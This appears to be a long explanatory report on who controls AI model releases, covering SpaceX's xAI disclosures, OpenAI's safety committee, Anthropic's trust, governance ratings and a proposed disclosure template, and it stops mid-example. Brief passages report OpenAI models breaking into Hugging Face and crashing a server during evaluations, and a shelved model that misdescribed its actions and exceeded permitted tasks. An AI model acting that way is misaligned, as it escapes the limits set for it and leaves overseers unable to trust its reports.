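Investors and politicians began writing about SpaceX's disclosures weeks before its shares started trading on 12 June 2026. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, wrote to the SEC on 6 May. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Financials Flagged as Concern to SEC by Advocacy Group* (2026) reports that SOC asked the agency to review SpaceX's transactions with Musk's other businesses, the accuracy of its financial disclosures, and the independence of its auditor.

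On 9 June the Council of Institutional Investors (2026), whose members include public pension funds, wrote to SpaceX to object to the combination of its governance terms and its provisions on shareholder lawsuits. The combination matters because outvoted shareholders may still be able to sue, and limits on lawsuits weaken that remedy too. Thirteen state financial and investment officers joined the effort and also raised the issue of the board's independence, according to the Comptroller of Maryland's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers* (2026).

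Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC on 10 June to delay SpaceX's IPO, citing what she called a questionable valuation and a flawed governance structure (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO*, 2026). SpaceX listed two days later.

These complaints mainly concern shareholders' money and their power over management. An investor worried about safety would need to ask for more, starting with xAI's record of safety incidents and its plan for governing safety after the merger. The record would show whether anyone had stopped or withdrawn a model, and the plan would have to specify who could do so now.

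SOC came closer to the subject of safety in a second letter to the SEC, dated 16 June. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) sets out the letter's argument. Most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March, and in March Musk posted that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SpaceX mentioned neither fact in its filing of 3 June, although it discussed the merger among events after the end of its financial year. SOC thought the departures might have reduced the value of xAI's assets, and that SpaceX should have explained whether it had tested them for impairment, a fall in recoverable value that a company must record as a loss.

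The accounting part of this complaint is weaker than it looks. The merger reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion, but because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX treated it as a deal between entities under common control. The buyer in such a deal normally records the assets at their existing book value, not at the new price. Even if xAI had lost half its market value in March, SpaceX would not have had $125 billion to write off, though it could still have needed to test the values already on its books for impairment.

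The complaint about personnel is stronger. SpaceX warned that turnover could harm morale and make its AI business harder to expand, and said it was still making personnel changes. But these warnings were too general to tell a reader that most of the founders had left. To know who could object to a Grok launch, a reader would have needed the names of the departed founders and their successors.

SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had already warned investors about the company's governance, so it was not a neutral analyst. But the departures and Musk's post are easy to check. The SEC declined to comment on a specific company, and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Bloomberg.

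The SEC's questions to SpaceX became public on 13 July. Its staff's first letter contained 56 comments, compared with an average of 22 in a recent Deloitte sample of 50 offerings. Usvyatsky and McKenna caution that other complicated companies have received as many or more. They also link the staff's comments to changes SpaceX made to its disclosures on risks and shareholders' rights. The SEC can therefore get a parent company to disclose more before it lists, but the public can read the SEC's questions only after the shares have gone on sale.

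Anyone following up SOC's complaint can check those letters for questions about impairment. A writer can also compare the first draft of a registration statement with the final one. If a paragraph on AI risk was added during the review, a regulator may have asked for it.

### What a parent adds and what it takes away

The best argument for a parent company is that a rich one can give its lab time to finish the tests. SpaceX's AI segment spent almost four times its revenue on capital projects in 2025. An independent lab in that position would need money from outside investors every few months, and any of them could ask for an earlier launch. Fortune notes that the merger with SpaceX offered a solution to xAI's huge need for money to buy chips, electricity and infrastructure.

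The figures support this only in part. Starlink's operating profit in 2025 was about $4.4 billion, less than the AI segment's operating loss, even before the segment's capital spending. SpaceX also owed $29.1 billion at the end of March 2026. The group needed outside money, so the pressure from investors had moved from the lab to its parent. That pressure continued in August, when the shares had fallen below their offer price of $135. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) describes investors as looking for Musk to deliver advances in AI.

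A parent can also take legal responsibility for its lab, but under American law, owning a subsidiary's shares does not usually make it liable for the subsidiary's debts. People suing the parent generally have to show that it took part in the harmful conduct or misused the corporate form. This is a practical reason to record who approved a launch, since an injured person has a better claim against the parent if one of its executives made the decision than if the subsidiary's managers made it alone.

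The case against ownership by a parent company is that one chief executive controls the money, the staff and the final decision. No outside investor has a contract that could slow a launch, and the lab may have no directors of its own who could refuse it. DeepMind's leaders appear to have shared this worry. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks without granting it.

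Independence would not have guaranteed caution, as the pressures on OpenAI and Anthropic show. A profitable parent with a careful chief executive could well be safer than a lab that is running out of money, but that safety depends on one person's judgment. At Meta and SpaceX, shareholders cannot remove that person without his own votes, so the arrangement could end quickly if he changed his mind or someone else took over.

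## Judging whether a safety committee or trust can overrule investors and managers

Almost everyone who can stop a release at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI answers to the parent's chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to put some of that power elsewhere. OpenAI has a safety committee inside the nonprofit that controls the company. Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its directors, and its board has a safety committee. To judge whether these bodies are independent, as people often call them, a reader needs to know whom the members are independent of and what they could do if they disagreed with that person.

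### Six questions

A reader can test any safety body by asking:

1. Who appoints the members?
2. Who can remove them, and how quickly?
3. Who pays them and their staff?
4. What else do they own or run?
5. What information reaches them, and does it arrive before the release?
6. Can they stop a release, or only advise against it?

Suppose Larkspur AI, the invented developer, creates a three-person safety panel with written power to block any launch. If the founder can replace the members at a day's notice, the panel can delay a launch by only a day. The veto is much stronger if only a court can remove them, but it is still useless if the product officer sends them the test results a week after the launch. Adding up a score would be misleading because one bad answer can make the veto useless even if the other answers are good.

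The power to remove members usually matters more than the power to appoint them, because a member nobody can dismiss has little to fear from the person who chose them. The question about pay should also cover staff, because part-time members with no analysts of their own depend on the company's employees to interpret test results.

### Why a stock exchange's definition is not enough

Stock exchanges define independent directors mainly to separate them from management. Nasdaq's rules, which apply to Anthropic, exclude anyone the company employs or has employed in the past three years, and anyone who received more than $120,000 from it in a year beyond directors' fees. The board must also decide that the director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment.

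A director who runs one of the company's customers automatically fails the test only if the customer's payments exceed $200,000 or 5% of the company's revenue, whichever is larger. Anthropic had about $35 billion of revenue in the year to September 2026, according to Mowshowitz. On that figure, a customer run by a director could spend about $1.75 billion a year with Anthropic before the director automatically failed the test.

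The exchange's definition covers part of what a reader needs to know about a director's pay and outside interests, but not who chose the director, what information the director receives, or whether the director can block a launch. It doesn't apply to trustees, because they are not directors.

OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange, but it has agreed to a similar test. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records the terms on which the state did not object to OpenAI's restructuring, requires most of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, but the board decides whether any other relationship could compromise a director's judgment.

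### The terms for OpenAI's committee

OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 as a group that would make recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it. By September he had left, and the members were Zico Kolter, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The Decoder reported that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

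The attorneys general of Delaware and California strengthened the position of OpenAI's nonprofit in October 2025. They had a say in the recapitalization because OpenAI was a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware with charitable assets in California. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new public benefit corporation and received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion (KPBS, 2025).

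Under the terms, the committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also promised a contract between the Foundation and the company that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not the stockholders' financial interests.

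That last rule is stricter than the balancing duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation, but its wording covers directors and committee members. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns release decisions to the chief executive, and it is less clear whether the rule binds Altman when he approves a release in that role.

The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. The chair must also receive everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. These powers come with its Class N shares, which are unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting shares of the same name. The Foundation's board can decide to give up the shares.

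These terms do not require OpenAI to tell the California or Delaware attorney general about individual release decisions, even if the committee blocks a model or lets a worrying one through. OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to certain larger changes, such as a new controlling owner or a different mission for the company. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

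California's office can also meet members of a different Foundation committee twice a year and senior people from the company every quarter, but the terms include no meetings with the safety committee. California can take a dispute over the terms to court in San Francisco, which gives it more leverage than a voluntary promise would.

### How independent the committee is in practice

The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and investors cannot vote them out. But until September 2026, every director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring. The same people were therefore supposed to both oversee and run the company. The terms require them to take annual training on their duties to each board from the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers.

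Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and each runs a company that is a significant enough customer to be profiled on OpenAI's website. The campaign thinks most of the directors have ties that could affect their judgment when safety and profit conflict. It concedes that Altman is the only employee or manager among them, so OpenAI meets a narrow definition of independence.

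The Foundation also has a financial interest, a stake in OpenAI that had grown to nearly $200 billion by September 2026. Directors can't keep that money for themselves, but it funds the Foundation's grants, and delaying a model could reduce it. In this sense the committee is part of one of OpenAI's largest owners, and the rule that members consider only the mission is what separates it from an owner's usual incentives.

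The terms do not set the members' pay, but they require the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board makes the final decision. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the staff works on overseeing the company.

The safety committee's weakest point is probably its access to information. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The committee's remit includes model development as well as release, so it could have intervened. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish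 whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

There is better evidence that the committee can delay a release. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" and that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. He said there had been no pushback. The campaign's quotes from the testimony do not include which models were delayed or for how long. Requests that managers accepted are also weaker evidence of the committee's power than an order they resisted would be.

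The limits of the committee's power over launches are uncertain because OpenAI has not published the approval contract or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. For example, if managers described a model's tendency to misreport its own work as a quality problem, they might argue that the launch did not need the committee's approval.

### What changed in September 2026

The terms required a second Foundation-only director within a year. On 9 September 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board and to the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer there.

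Christiano's appointment seems to satisfy Delaware, which asked for two Foundation directors, including the chair, who do not serve on the company's board. California's narrower wording requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means in office when the parties signed in October 2025, Christiano does not count, though California may well accept him anyway. The Foundation linked his appointment to the attorneys general's terms in its announcement but did not state that it meets this one, so a writer should ask OpenAI or the state before reporting compliance.

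Christiano does not seem to have been chosen to agree with management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also works as an adviser to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models, and will recuse himself there from model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI. A complete entry for him would disclose this job and state whether he kept any OpenAI shares from his time as an employee.

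### Anthropic's trust as an overseer

TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic's executives picked the first five members of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, looking for expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise. Christiano was one of the five, along with Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, and Kanika Bahl, who ran the development charity Evidence Action. Christiano left before joining the government in April 2024, and the trust had not filled his seat when TIME published. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

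This matters more if people expect trustees to judge whether a model is safe than if the trust only has to choose good directors, as it does through its Class T share. Anthropic has said it expects its board to "make the decisions of consequence". The trust cannot block a launch itself, so it would have to either persuade its directors to act or replace them.

Anthropic's trustees held no equity in the company in 2024, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. A reader would still need to know who pays them and whether the organisations they run receive donations from Anthropic or its staff. Many employees have pledged shares to charity, so a trustee who runs a charity could gain from a higher share price without owning any stock.

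The trust gets advance notice of actions that could significantly change Anthropic or its business, which might not include a routine model release. The trust's role in Anthropic's risk reports therefore needs a precise description, including when trustees receive the reports. Trustees can press the directors to delay a launch if they receive a report a month earlier, but can only ask questions afterwards if they receive it on launch day.

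Anthropic differs most from OpenAI in how its overseers can be removed. Fried and Reiter describe a "kill switch" with which a supermajority of stockholders could dismiss the trust's overseers. They wrote in May 2026, before Anthropic created its current share classes.

### The safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board

Anthropic's prospectus also names a safety and risk committee. KSL reports that its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in President Trump's White House. Narasimhan has relevant experience, because drug companies cannot sell a product until a regulator has reviewed its safety data. Neither man's job is in AI safety, so the quality of the advice they receive will matter a lot.

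The committee's charter should establish whether it can stop a release or only report to the board, and what happens if its two members disagree. It also matters which shareholders elected each member, because the trust can remove a director it elected, while a director in one of the other three seats depends on the founders' Class F share for re-election. If Novartis is a customer of Anthropic, a disclosure should give the size of the contract.

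| Question | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust | Anthropic's board committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints? | The Foundation's board, which picks its own successors | Anthropic's executives chose the first trustees | Normally the board |
| Who can remove? | Normally the Foundation's board | A supermajority of stockholders, on the terms before the listing | The board, or whoever elects the director |
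| Who pays? | Not set in the terms; the company provides resources free | To be established | Anthropic; director pay appears in its filings |
| Other interests | Christiano advises a government testing centre | No equity in 2024; some first trustees ran charities | Narasimhan runs Novartis |
| Information | The chair receives whatever the company's directors do | Notice of actions that could significantly change the company | Check the charter |
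| Can it stop a release? | Yes | Only through the directors it elects | Check the charter |

### How OpenAI's directors lost in November 2023

OpenAI's 2023 board would have done well on most of the six questions. The directors chose their own successors, no investor could remove them, and they could dismiss the chief executive. They were less well informed, since Altman had not told them about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India.

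In November, OpenAI's directors fired Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. According to Fried and Reiter, concern for the safety mission was apparently at least part of the reason. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff all pressed for his return. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino, which would have left the directors in control of a company with few staff. Altman returned as chief executive after five days, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board.

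The staff held valuable shares, and the crisis endangered a valuation of more than $80 billion. That gave them a financial reason to want Altman back, but they may also have been loyal to him or angry at a decision the board had barely explained. Investors also needed the staff's support to influence the outcome. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI, and its offer of jobs put pressure on the board only because so many employees were willing to accept it.

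The directors therefore had the legal power to act but could not make the decision last. Anyone judging a safety body should ask what would happen in the week after it used its power, and who could force it to reverse its decision. The answer depends a lot on what the body is trying to do. Dismissing a popular chief executive put the whole company at risk, whereas delaying a model by a few weeks does the company much less harm and gives employees little reason to resign. The committee's two delays apparently met no resistance, which fits that pattern.

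### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

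Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". But Rai attributes the decision to OpenAI as a whole and does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. Jain may have made or recommended the decision, or only explained it.

If Altman accepted advice from his own staff, the episode is evidence that OpenAI's managers will give up a launch for safety. It would be evidence of the committee's power only if the committee had demanded the delay, or if managers had expected it to. Kolter's testimony can't settle this because he gave it four months earlier. Christiano had joined the committee less than three weeks before the announcement, but there is no public evidence that he influenced the delay. OpenAI could answer the question by disclosing when the committee reviewed the model and what it decided.

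### Whether such bodies do more harm than good

Fried and Reiter's paper, which Gioino reported on in June 2026, is the most direct academic criticism of these arrangements. It warns that "mission guardians" can do too much, as they did at Ben & Jerry's, as well as too little, which is the usual worry. Investors cannot replace the guardians, and a goal like benefiting humanity is too open-ended for a company to reward them for achieving it.

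Their main example from AI is the 2023 crisis at OpenAI. Fried told Fortune that the directors had not trusted Altman to lead a safe OpenAI, but that he was still there, while some leading researchers and the directors who cared about safety had left.

The harm to investors is easier to show than the harm to safety. OpenAI nearly collapsed within days, but some of the researchers might have left even if the board had not dismissed Sam Altman. Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was criticising the company's priorities, which may have been what already worried the directors when they dismissed Altman. Showing that the dismissal made OpenAI less safe would require knowing how the company would have developed without it.

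Fried prefers Anthropic's kill switch, because guardians who fear dismissal will back off before they do serious damage. On the six questions, however, the switch is a weakness, because trustees who back off when investors object can't reliably protect anyone else from those investors. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this drawback and say they don't know whether society is better off with OpenAI's more secure guardians. They also doubt that one or two cautious companies can achieve much, because rivals without guardians will take the business they turn down.

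Fried thinks OpenAI's restructuring left its directors about as free to act as they were in 2023. He doesn't expect the current directors to do anything drastic, but a governance structure has to work for decades, under directors who haven't been chosen yet. He also suggests that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the terms if investors disliked them at an initial public offering. California's agreement can end only with the written consent of both sides, so the state could refuse.

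Defenders of these bodies make fairly modest claims. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the restructuring's outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. A post on LexBlog argues that structure cannot prevent a failure of governance but can make it visible. Its example is the US Department of Defense's confrontation with Anthropic in February 2026, when Anthropic resisted the government's demands and OpenAI, which has a more elaborate structure, did not visibly do so. The post attributes the difference to the leaders' conviction.

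Making failure visible is a reasonable defence of a safety committee, but it holds only if outsiders can see what the committee did. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives its committee the right of approval, and there is no public list of the models the committee delayed. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which would be a natural place for the contract and the list.

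### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

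The accord is not legally binding, so owners can keep the power to choose or dismiss the committee's members. This matters most at Meta and xAI, where Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have enough votes to replace directors who oppose them. Even a committee made up entirely of people from outside management might be unable to refuse the controlling shareholder for long. If a company cites the accord as evidence of independent oversight, a reader should ask for the committee's charter and who can remove each member.

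## Writing and checking a complete disclosure

Several organisations grade AI developers on their governance. The grading criteria are a reasonable starting point for a disclosure, and the results show what developers publish voluntarily.

### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, two of which directly concern control. "Company Structure & Mandate" covers a developer's ownership and legal form, and whether they include "enforceable commitments that prioritize safety over profit incentives". "Risk Governance" covers who is responsible for each risk and whether there is independent oversight.

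Seven outside experts graded the evidence, each in the areas they knew. The institute converted their letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them. It published grades for six areas but not for individual indicators. Company Structure & Mandate is one of four indicators in the Governance and Accountability area, and the other three all concern whistleblowing. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, so a good grade in that area could mostly reflect a good whistleblowing policy.

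SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues applied SaferAI's 65 weighted criteria to 12 companies. A framework scores 0% for a practice it doesn't mention and 100% for one the company has implemented in an exemplary way, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The median score for risk governance was 20%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most of what a good framework needs already exists somewhere in the industry. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

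The criterion most closely related to release decisions is whether a company has "defined protocols for how to make go/no-go decisions". The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) makes this criterion a quarter of the decision-making score, which is a quarter of the governance score, which is a quarter of the company's overall score. The criterion therefore counts for about 1.6% of the overall score.

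| Developer | Governance and Accountability, 2026 | Safety Frameworks, 2026 | SaferAI decision-making score, 2025 | SaferAI go/no-go score, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B | B− | 44% | 75% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 28% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | 13% | 50% |
| Meta | D+ | C− | 30% | 75% |
| xAI | F | D | 40% | 10% |

xAI beat OpenAI on decision-making because it scored 75% for having someone responsible for each risk, even though it had almost nothing on how it decides to release a model. Anyone citing these ratings should quote the narrowest score available. SaferAI also updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 2025 figures are a guide to the method more than to the companies' current position.

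*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from the Stanford research centre CRFM, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The new indicators cover data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, according to the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). These subjects matter to people who use or study models, but a high score on them would not show who controls a release.

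The Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators, SaferAI's four criteria on decision-making and the Stanford index's new subjects do not cover affiliated decision-makers. A developer could do well on all of them without revealing that an investor employs half of its release committee.

The Future of Life Institute's survey asks developers about their outside evaluators' financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence. OpenAI answered that METR and the American and British government testers had none of the three. It said only that Irregular, Apollo and SecureBio had no governance ties. Google DeepMind replied that it pays its evaluators, but never on condition that they reach a particular conclusion. A developer that can classify its testers' ties in this way could do the same for the people who approve its models.

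### Which developers identify a decider

The Future of Life Institute also compares what each safety framework says about decisions, using versions in force in June 2026. Some had changed a good deal since 2025.

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions, and the chief executive makes the final judgment on whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve the risk report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk its competitors already pose. In that one case the trust has a direct say, in addition to its power over directors.
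- Meta has replaced the unnamed leadership team of its 2025 framework with two job titles. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for more tests or safeguards, and a launch needs the Chief AI Officer's approval.
- Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". The institute could not tell which internal body could halt a launch independently of the executives.
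- xAI does not define who decides.

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which Partnership on AI wrote with companies, academics and civil society groups, recommends that developers set guidelines on when not to release a model. A disclosure also needs to identify who applies those guidelines, and other industries have more experience identifying who makes such decisions.

### Nuclear reactors and foreign owners

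Under the US Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cannot license a commercial reactor if it knows or has reason to believe that a foreign person, company or government owns, controls or dominates the applicant. Since 2024 the commission has been able to make exceptions for owners from most allied countries. Congress wrote the ban to protect national security, but the NRC's method would also work for the problem of owners who rush a launch.

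Applicants have to identify their directors and principal officers, with their citizenship. The NRC's staff look beyond share ownership to who can appoint managers, who has lent the applicant money and what its contracts allow. They have no fixed percentage at which control begins. A foreign owner's power to direct the applicant's decisions counts even if the owner has never used it. The same rule would be useful for AI disclosures, which would then have had to include Microsoft's unused right to appoint an OpenAI director.

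If the staff find a problem, the applicant can propose a "negation action plan", which takes particular decisions away from the foreign owner. The plan might give American directors sole authority over nuclear safety, or change a loan agreement that gives the lender too much influence. When the French utility EDF bought 49.99% of Constellation's nuclear business in 2009, the plan gave an American chairman the casting vote on safety, security and reliability.

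An AI developer could write a similar plan for its largest investor. Suppose the cloud company that supplies Larkspur AI, the invented developer, bought 45% of its votes. The cloud company could still vote on mergers and dividends but give up any say in releases, withdrawals and the appointment of safety staff. The plan would also have to protect the safety team's budget, since an investor who can't approve a launch can still leave the team too little money for tests.

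Such plans work less well when a company has only one owner. EDF later became the sole owner of UniStar, which wanted to build a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. A licensing board ruled UniStar ineligible in 2012, and the commission upheld the ruling in 2013. Labs such as Google DeepMind and xAI are in a comparable position, because the parent could eventually take back control of any decision it had given up. The NRC can also refuse a licence, and the closest equivalent for AI developers is probably OpenAI's agreement with California.

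### Clinical trials and financial interests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with people who could make money from a product whose safety they help to judge. Under Part 54 of its regulations, a company seeking approval for a drug or medical device must report certain financial interests of the investigators who ran the clinical trials it relies on:

- any payment whose size depends on the result of the trial
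- a patent or other proprietary interest in the product
- any shares or options in a sponsor that has no public share price, or more than $50,000 of shares in a listed one
- more than $25,000 in other payments from the sponsor, such as consulting fees, on top of the cost of the trial

The interests of the investigator's spouse and dependent children count too. The limits on listed shares and other payments apply during the trial and for a year after it ends, which makes it harder to avoid disclosing a reward by delaying it until the trial is over.

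For each investigator, the company either certifies that there is no financial interest to report or discloses the interest and describes what it did to limit bias. An interest does not disqualify the investigator, but the FDA can audit the data, ask for further analysis or another study, or disregard the results.

AI developers could adopt most of this directly, including the signed statement that someone has no ties. The $50,000 threshold would need changing. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, it comes to about 600 shares, and many employees probably own more. An engineer with 700 shares and Dario Amodei with about 245 million would both fall in the "over $50,000" category. Splitting that category into bands would be more informative, such as $50,000 to $1 million, $1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and over $100 million.

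The FDA's experience also supports the objection that disclosure turns into box-ticking. In 2009 the US health department's inspector general found that 42% of the marketing applications the FDA had approved lacked complete financial information, even though companies had a form to fill in, and that only 1% of investigators had disclosed an interest. A rule for AI developers would need some consequence for a blank field, such as a daily fine or a refusal to accept the filing. Asking for dates and numbers would also help, because they are harder to copy from last year's statement than assurances are.

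### The template

The template below has eight fields. "Required" means a law in force in early December 2026 mandates the information. "Voluntary" means at least one large developer has published it by choice. "Proposed" means no AI law requires it and none of the frameworks compared above includes it.

| Field | What to write | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | Model and version; whether this is a release, wider access, a delay or a withdrawal; the date | Required by California for the release of new or substantially modified models; voluntary for delays |
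| Decider | Name, job title and legal employer of whoever accepted the remaining risk | Job title voluntary; name proposed |
| Ties | Employer, who appointed the person, shareholdings by band, other payments from an investor or parent | Partly required for directors and top executives of listed companies; proposed for everyone else |
| Recusal rule | Which ties exclude a person, who enforces this, and how many votes are then needed | Proposed |
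| Power to block or reverse | Each person or body with this power, the votes needed and any deadline | Voluntary, in part |
| Dissent | Votes on each side, the main reason for each, and any safety advice the decider rejected | Proposed |
| Use of the power since the last report | Number of decisions reviewed, delayed, refused and reversed | Proposed |
| Date and signatory | The period covered, and the name of the person who vouches for the statement | Proposed |

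From January, New York State will also require its ownership statement, which need not identify the decider.

The decider field should normally contain one name. When seven people approve a model, each may assume the other six would have noticed a problem, and afterwards outsiders can't tell who was responsible. Naming one person who accepts the remaining risk helps with this diffusion of responsibility. Developers may object that this creates a scapegoat, especially if the chief executive gives the job to someone junior. The template also has fields for who could have blocked the decision and what advice the decider had, which partly guards against this.

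Some employees could face harassment or threats if the public knew that they had approved or delayed a popular model. This is a good reason to list junior staff by job title and ties instead of by name. The argument is weaker for directors and senior executives, whose names and photographs are usually already on the company's website. A regulator can hold the full list and check that "a member of the security team" is a real person with the ties described.

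Developers are also likely to say that the statement would expose trade secrets, though a vote count or a director's employer is hard to describe as one. The timing of an unreleased model is more sensitive, because a rival that learns of a three-month delay can plan its own launch around it. Reasons for dissent might also describe a weakness that attackers could use. A workable rule would require developers to send the full statement to a regulator at once and publish it when the model launches, or after six months if it never does, with any dangerous technical details removed. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that private disclosure alone cannot create the trust that public transparency does. On that view, a confidential filing justifies delaying publication but doesn't replace it.

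Committee members who expect the public to read their objections in the dissent field may speak less freely, or may object to everything to protect themselves. Publishing the count and the reasons without matching them to names would reduce this problem but not remove it in a small committee, where colleagues can usually guess who objected. However, if the votes split exactly between members with ties and members without them, the statement should disclose this, because it is what an outside reader most needs to know.

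### A committee of seven

Suppose Larkspur replaces its product officer with a seven-member release committee. The cloud company, called Halden here, now owns 12% of Larkspur and sells its models. Three committee members have ties to Halden. One works for Halden, one joined Larkspur's board as Halden's nominee, and one owns a large block of Halden's shares. Because the other four have no such ties, Larkspur could truthfully tell the public that most of the committee is independent of Halden.

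How much power the three have depends on the voting rule. Under the first rule, a model stays unreleased until four members vote to release it. Under the second, a model launches on its planned date unless five members vote to delay it.

| Who votes together | Four votes needed to release | Five votes needed to delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The three with ties, for the launch | They need one more vote | The model launches, whatever the others want |
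| The three with ties, against the launch | They need one more vote to stop it | They need two more votes to stop it |
| The four without ties, for the launch | The model launches | The model launches |
| The four without ties, against the launch | The model stays unreleased | The model launches, because they are one vote short |

Under the first rule, Halden's three members can neither release a model nor block one without help, but they are still influential. If they always voted for release and each of the other four members tossed a coin, the committee would release the model 15 times out of 16, or about 94% of the time. If all seven tossed coins, it would release the model half the time. Real members don't vote at random, so these figures only illustrate the influence of three reliable votes.

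Absences also help the three members with ties to Halden. If one of the four members without ties is ill and Larkspur still requires four votes, the other three need a vote from Halden's side to release anything.

Under the second rule, the three can force a launch that most of the committee opposes, because four votes to delay are not enough. The statement that "most members are independent" is still true but almost useless, because the model launches by default. A disclosure should therefore always state what happens if the committee can't agree or doesn't meet.

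Larkspur could address this by making the three members step aside, but the recusal rule would also have to state a new threshold, such as three of the four remaining members. Keeping the current thresholds would make things worse. A release under the first rule would need the votes of all four remaining members, and a delay under the second rule would be impossible because it needs five votes.

Larkspur could also keep all seven members and require four votes for a release, including at least three from members without ties. In the coin-tossing comparison, that reduces the chance of a launch from 94% to about 31%. Halden's three members could still explain what customers need and vote, but they would have to persuade at least three of the other four.

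### A weak disclosure and a sound one

Suppose Larkspur used the second rule in March 2027 to decide whether to release a model called L-4. All four members without ties voted to delay it, and it launched anyway. A weak disclosure might read:

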